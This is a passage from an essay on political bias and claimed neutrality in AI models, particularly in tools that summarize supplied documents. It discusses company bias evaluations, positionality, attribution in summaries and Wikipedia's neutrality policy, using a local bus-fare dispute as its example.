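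The comparison also wasn't entirely fair, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. Anthropic reports that such prompts can make a substantial difference. The lack of a prompt might account for some of GPT-5's lower score, but it can't explain why Gemini did best.

Graders from different companies mostly agreed. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar evaluation. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. From Harding's argument, we would expect graders with similar training to agree often, and their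 agreement can't reveal an assumption they all share.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. The worst overall scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

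OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If only one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 10 percent of the political ones.

Newer models have since replaced those in both tests. More importantly for source-grounded tools, Anthropic's test consists of single short requests, and OpenAI excluded web search from its test because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would summarize 50 supplied documents.

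### A view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) hopes for more than an approximation. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the rules of society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents, so that nobody could favor themselves. Real people can't forget who they are. A language model has no class or childhood to forget, and its training text contains accounts from people in many positions. Neuman suggests that a model might instead approach impartiality by accumulating identities, and he calls the result a "view from everywhere".

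Neuman acknowledges that a model's impartial-sounding answer could come from impartial reasoning, but it could also be an average of the training text, reflect the views of the educated institutions that produced much of that text, or result from tuning that rewards inclusive language. To distinguish these explanations, he proposes describing a conflict among made-up groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, then repeating it with familiar labels. If the model's judgment changes when only the labels do, it was responding to associations with the labels. Neuman promises data in his abstract, but the paper contains only a hypothesis and designs for tests.

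Neuman raises a difficulty that would remain even if the test succeeded. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined a chooser who doesn't know which person they will be, but Harsanyi concluded that the chooser should maximize average welfare, and Rawls that the worst-off should come first. The same disagreement applies to a summarizer with no stake in Harwick. It could open with whatever affected the most people or with the passengers who lost the most, and having no identity wouldn't settle which.

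The training text also doesn't represent everyone equally. Neuman notes that wealthy, literate and English-speaking groups produce more of it, and that outsiders wrote many of the descriptions of marginalized people. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the supposed view from everywhere is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Haraway had made a related complaint about relativism, that claiming to stand everywhere equally can be a way to avoid taking a particular position.

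### Stating the position

Murray-Rust and colleagues want people to ask where a model's output comes from rather than whether it is biased. They call this positionality, a social science term for the social and intellectual position from which a researcher speaks. Researchers sometimes publish a statement of their positionality so readers can take it into account.

A model's position, on this account, builds up in layers. At each layer Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish who made it, what they intended, and what it actually does. C4's filter is a case where the last two came apart. For a source-grounded tool the layers look roughly like this:

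| Layer | Who shapes it | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer and countless authors | Rarely |
| Tuning | The developer and its paid raters | Only through published guidelines |
| System instructions | The company that runs the tool | Usually not |
| Search and interface | The tool's designers | In part, through the cited passages |
| Supplied documents | The user and the documents' authors | Yes |
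| Question | The user | Yes |

They answer two objections. The first is that a concept built by and for marginalized people is being applied to corporate technology. They reply that the concept was meant to explain why some people get too little credit, and that it can equally explain why a machine that sounds confident gets too much. The second is that a model isn't a speaker and can't be held to account. They agree, but argue that users treat its output as speech anyway, so it is useful to ask where that speech comes from.

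Their case against the word "bias" is less convincing for summaries of documents. They argue that ordinary use of a language model provides no standard for output to deviate from. A notebook provides at least a partial one, because a reader can compare the summary's proportions with those of the sources.

It is also unclear what a useful statement of position would contain. No one can describe the combined effect of all six layers, and Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that people have to work it out from the model's behavior. Asking the model isn't reliable either, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a model's analysis of its own bias could amplify the bias.

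### Whether the companies claim to speak from nowhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues also say that AI companies present their models as speaking from nowhere. They cite the two posts about even-handedness, but those posts are more guarded.

OpenAI's goal sounds close to a view from nowhere. Its post begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and the company wants the model to be "objective by default". But OpenAI also reports that even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias, and that an answer can be slanted although every fact in it is correct. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the company's user-level defaults for its models. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that users or developers can override defaults at that level. The objective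 point of view is therefore a setting that users can change, and OpenAI doesn't present it as the lack of any standpoint.

Anthropic states that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". In its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks for balanced information and neutral terms, and compares withholding political opinions to what most professionals do when dealing with the public. Businesses that build on Claude may change these defaults. The constitution also commits Claude to many values, including opposition to illegitimate concentrations of power, so it does not give Claude a view from nowhere.

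So neither company claims a view from nowhere in Nagel's sense. But Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", which comes close to what Rosen criticizes. A bank clerk can hide political opinions without harming customers because those opinions don't affect account balances, whereas a hidden leaning in a summary could affect which facts the reader gets.

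The companies also have reasons to sound neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Harrison (2025) describes Stanford research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. When prompted to be more neutral, many of the models gave answers that more users trusted.

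### What grounding changes

A grounded summary takes on the standpoint of whoever wrote the documents, such as a council whose press releases fill the notebook. The model also adds its own pattern of emphasis.

That isn't necessarily a loss. A general chatbot's answer about the fare increase draws on text that the user can't identify. In a notebook, the user can see that the council wrote all the sources, which is the kind of disclosure Rosen asks for. Grounding shows the user one influence on the tool's position but leaves training, tuning and system instructions as hidden as before.

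The advantage disappears with attribution drift. If the tool states that the fare increase was necessary to protect services, without attributing the claim to the council, it hides the council's interest in the matter and the fact that the model included this claim and left out another. The summary then looks like a view from nowhere, although it combines the council's view with the model's.

Keeping attributions is therefore the easiest improvement available, though it can go wrong in the way Rosen describes. Suppose the notebook also holds the operations report, with its ridership figures. A tool could write, "The council says ridership held up, while the passengers' group says it fell." Both attributions are correct, and a faithfulness checker would pass the sentence. But it presents the matter as a difference of opinion and leaves out the figures that settle it, which the reader most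 needs. A better summary would attribute both statements and add that the operations report shows a fall of a million trips.

The documents can show whether ridership fell, provided their figures are right. But whether the increase was worth it depends on how much one values punctuality relative to low fares, so the summary should attribute each view to whoever holds it.

### Abstracts, encyclopedias and agreed procedures

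People have relied on summaries for centuries, understanding that they reflect a point of view. The abstract of a scientific paper has named authors with an obvious interest in making the work look good, and readers allow for that. Journals limit this bias with conventions, such as requiring authors to report methods and results under fixed headings.

An encyclopedia entry is a closer comparison, since it draws on many sources and its authors are harder to identify. Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable published sources, roughly in proportion to their prominence there, and not to state opinions as facts. This policy still reflects a standpoint, because it relies on established publishers and leaves little space for views that few of them have printed. Wikipedia does provide a public rule, a record of every edit, and a page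 where people can argue that an article breaks the rule.

Giving a model Wikipedia's neutrality policy doesn't reproduce the whole process editors use to apply it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked models to detect edits that violated the policy, and the models were right only 64 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better. But even a model that applied the policy perfectly would lack the arguments among editors that settle cases the policy leaves open.

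Fairness of this kind is different from having no standpoint. Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies these distinctions to AI. Rawls thought that no one could achieve all of them together, and that neutrality of effect was plainly impossible. Someone with no wish to help either side could summarize the Harwick sources using a rule that both sides accept, and the summary could still leave most readers opposed to the fare increase.

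An agreed procedure might let the council and the passengers' group each pick two facts from the sources. The tool then states all four in plain terms, names the source of each, and alternates between the sides, with a coin toss to decide who goes first. Neither side can complain that the tool favored the other, because both accepted the rule before they saw the result. The summary still has a standpoint, because it treats the dispute as having exactly two sides of equal weight, and people who gave up the bus altogether had no say in the rule.

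Harding's question about who is missing therefore applies to the procedure as much as to the sources. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI says it has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. This is a step toward agreement on a procedure, although the company still decides what to do with the feedback. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can at least see them and propose alternatives.

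A source-grounded tool could do something similar on a small scale by printing its rule above each summary, such as "Equal space for each of the three sources, oldest first, opinions attributed." A reader could check the summary against that rule in a minute or two. If the rule suits the council better than its passengers, the passengers can object to it and ask for a summary under a different one.
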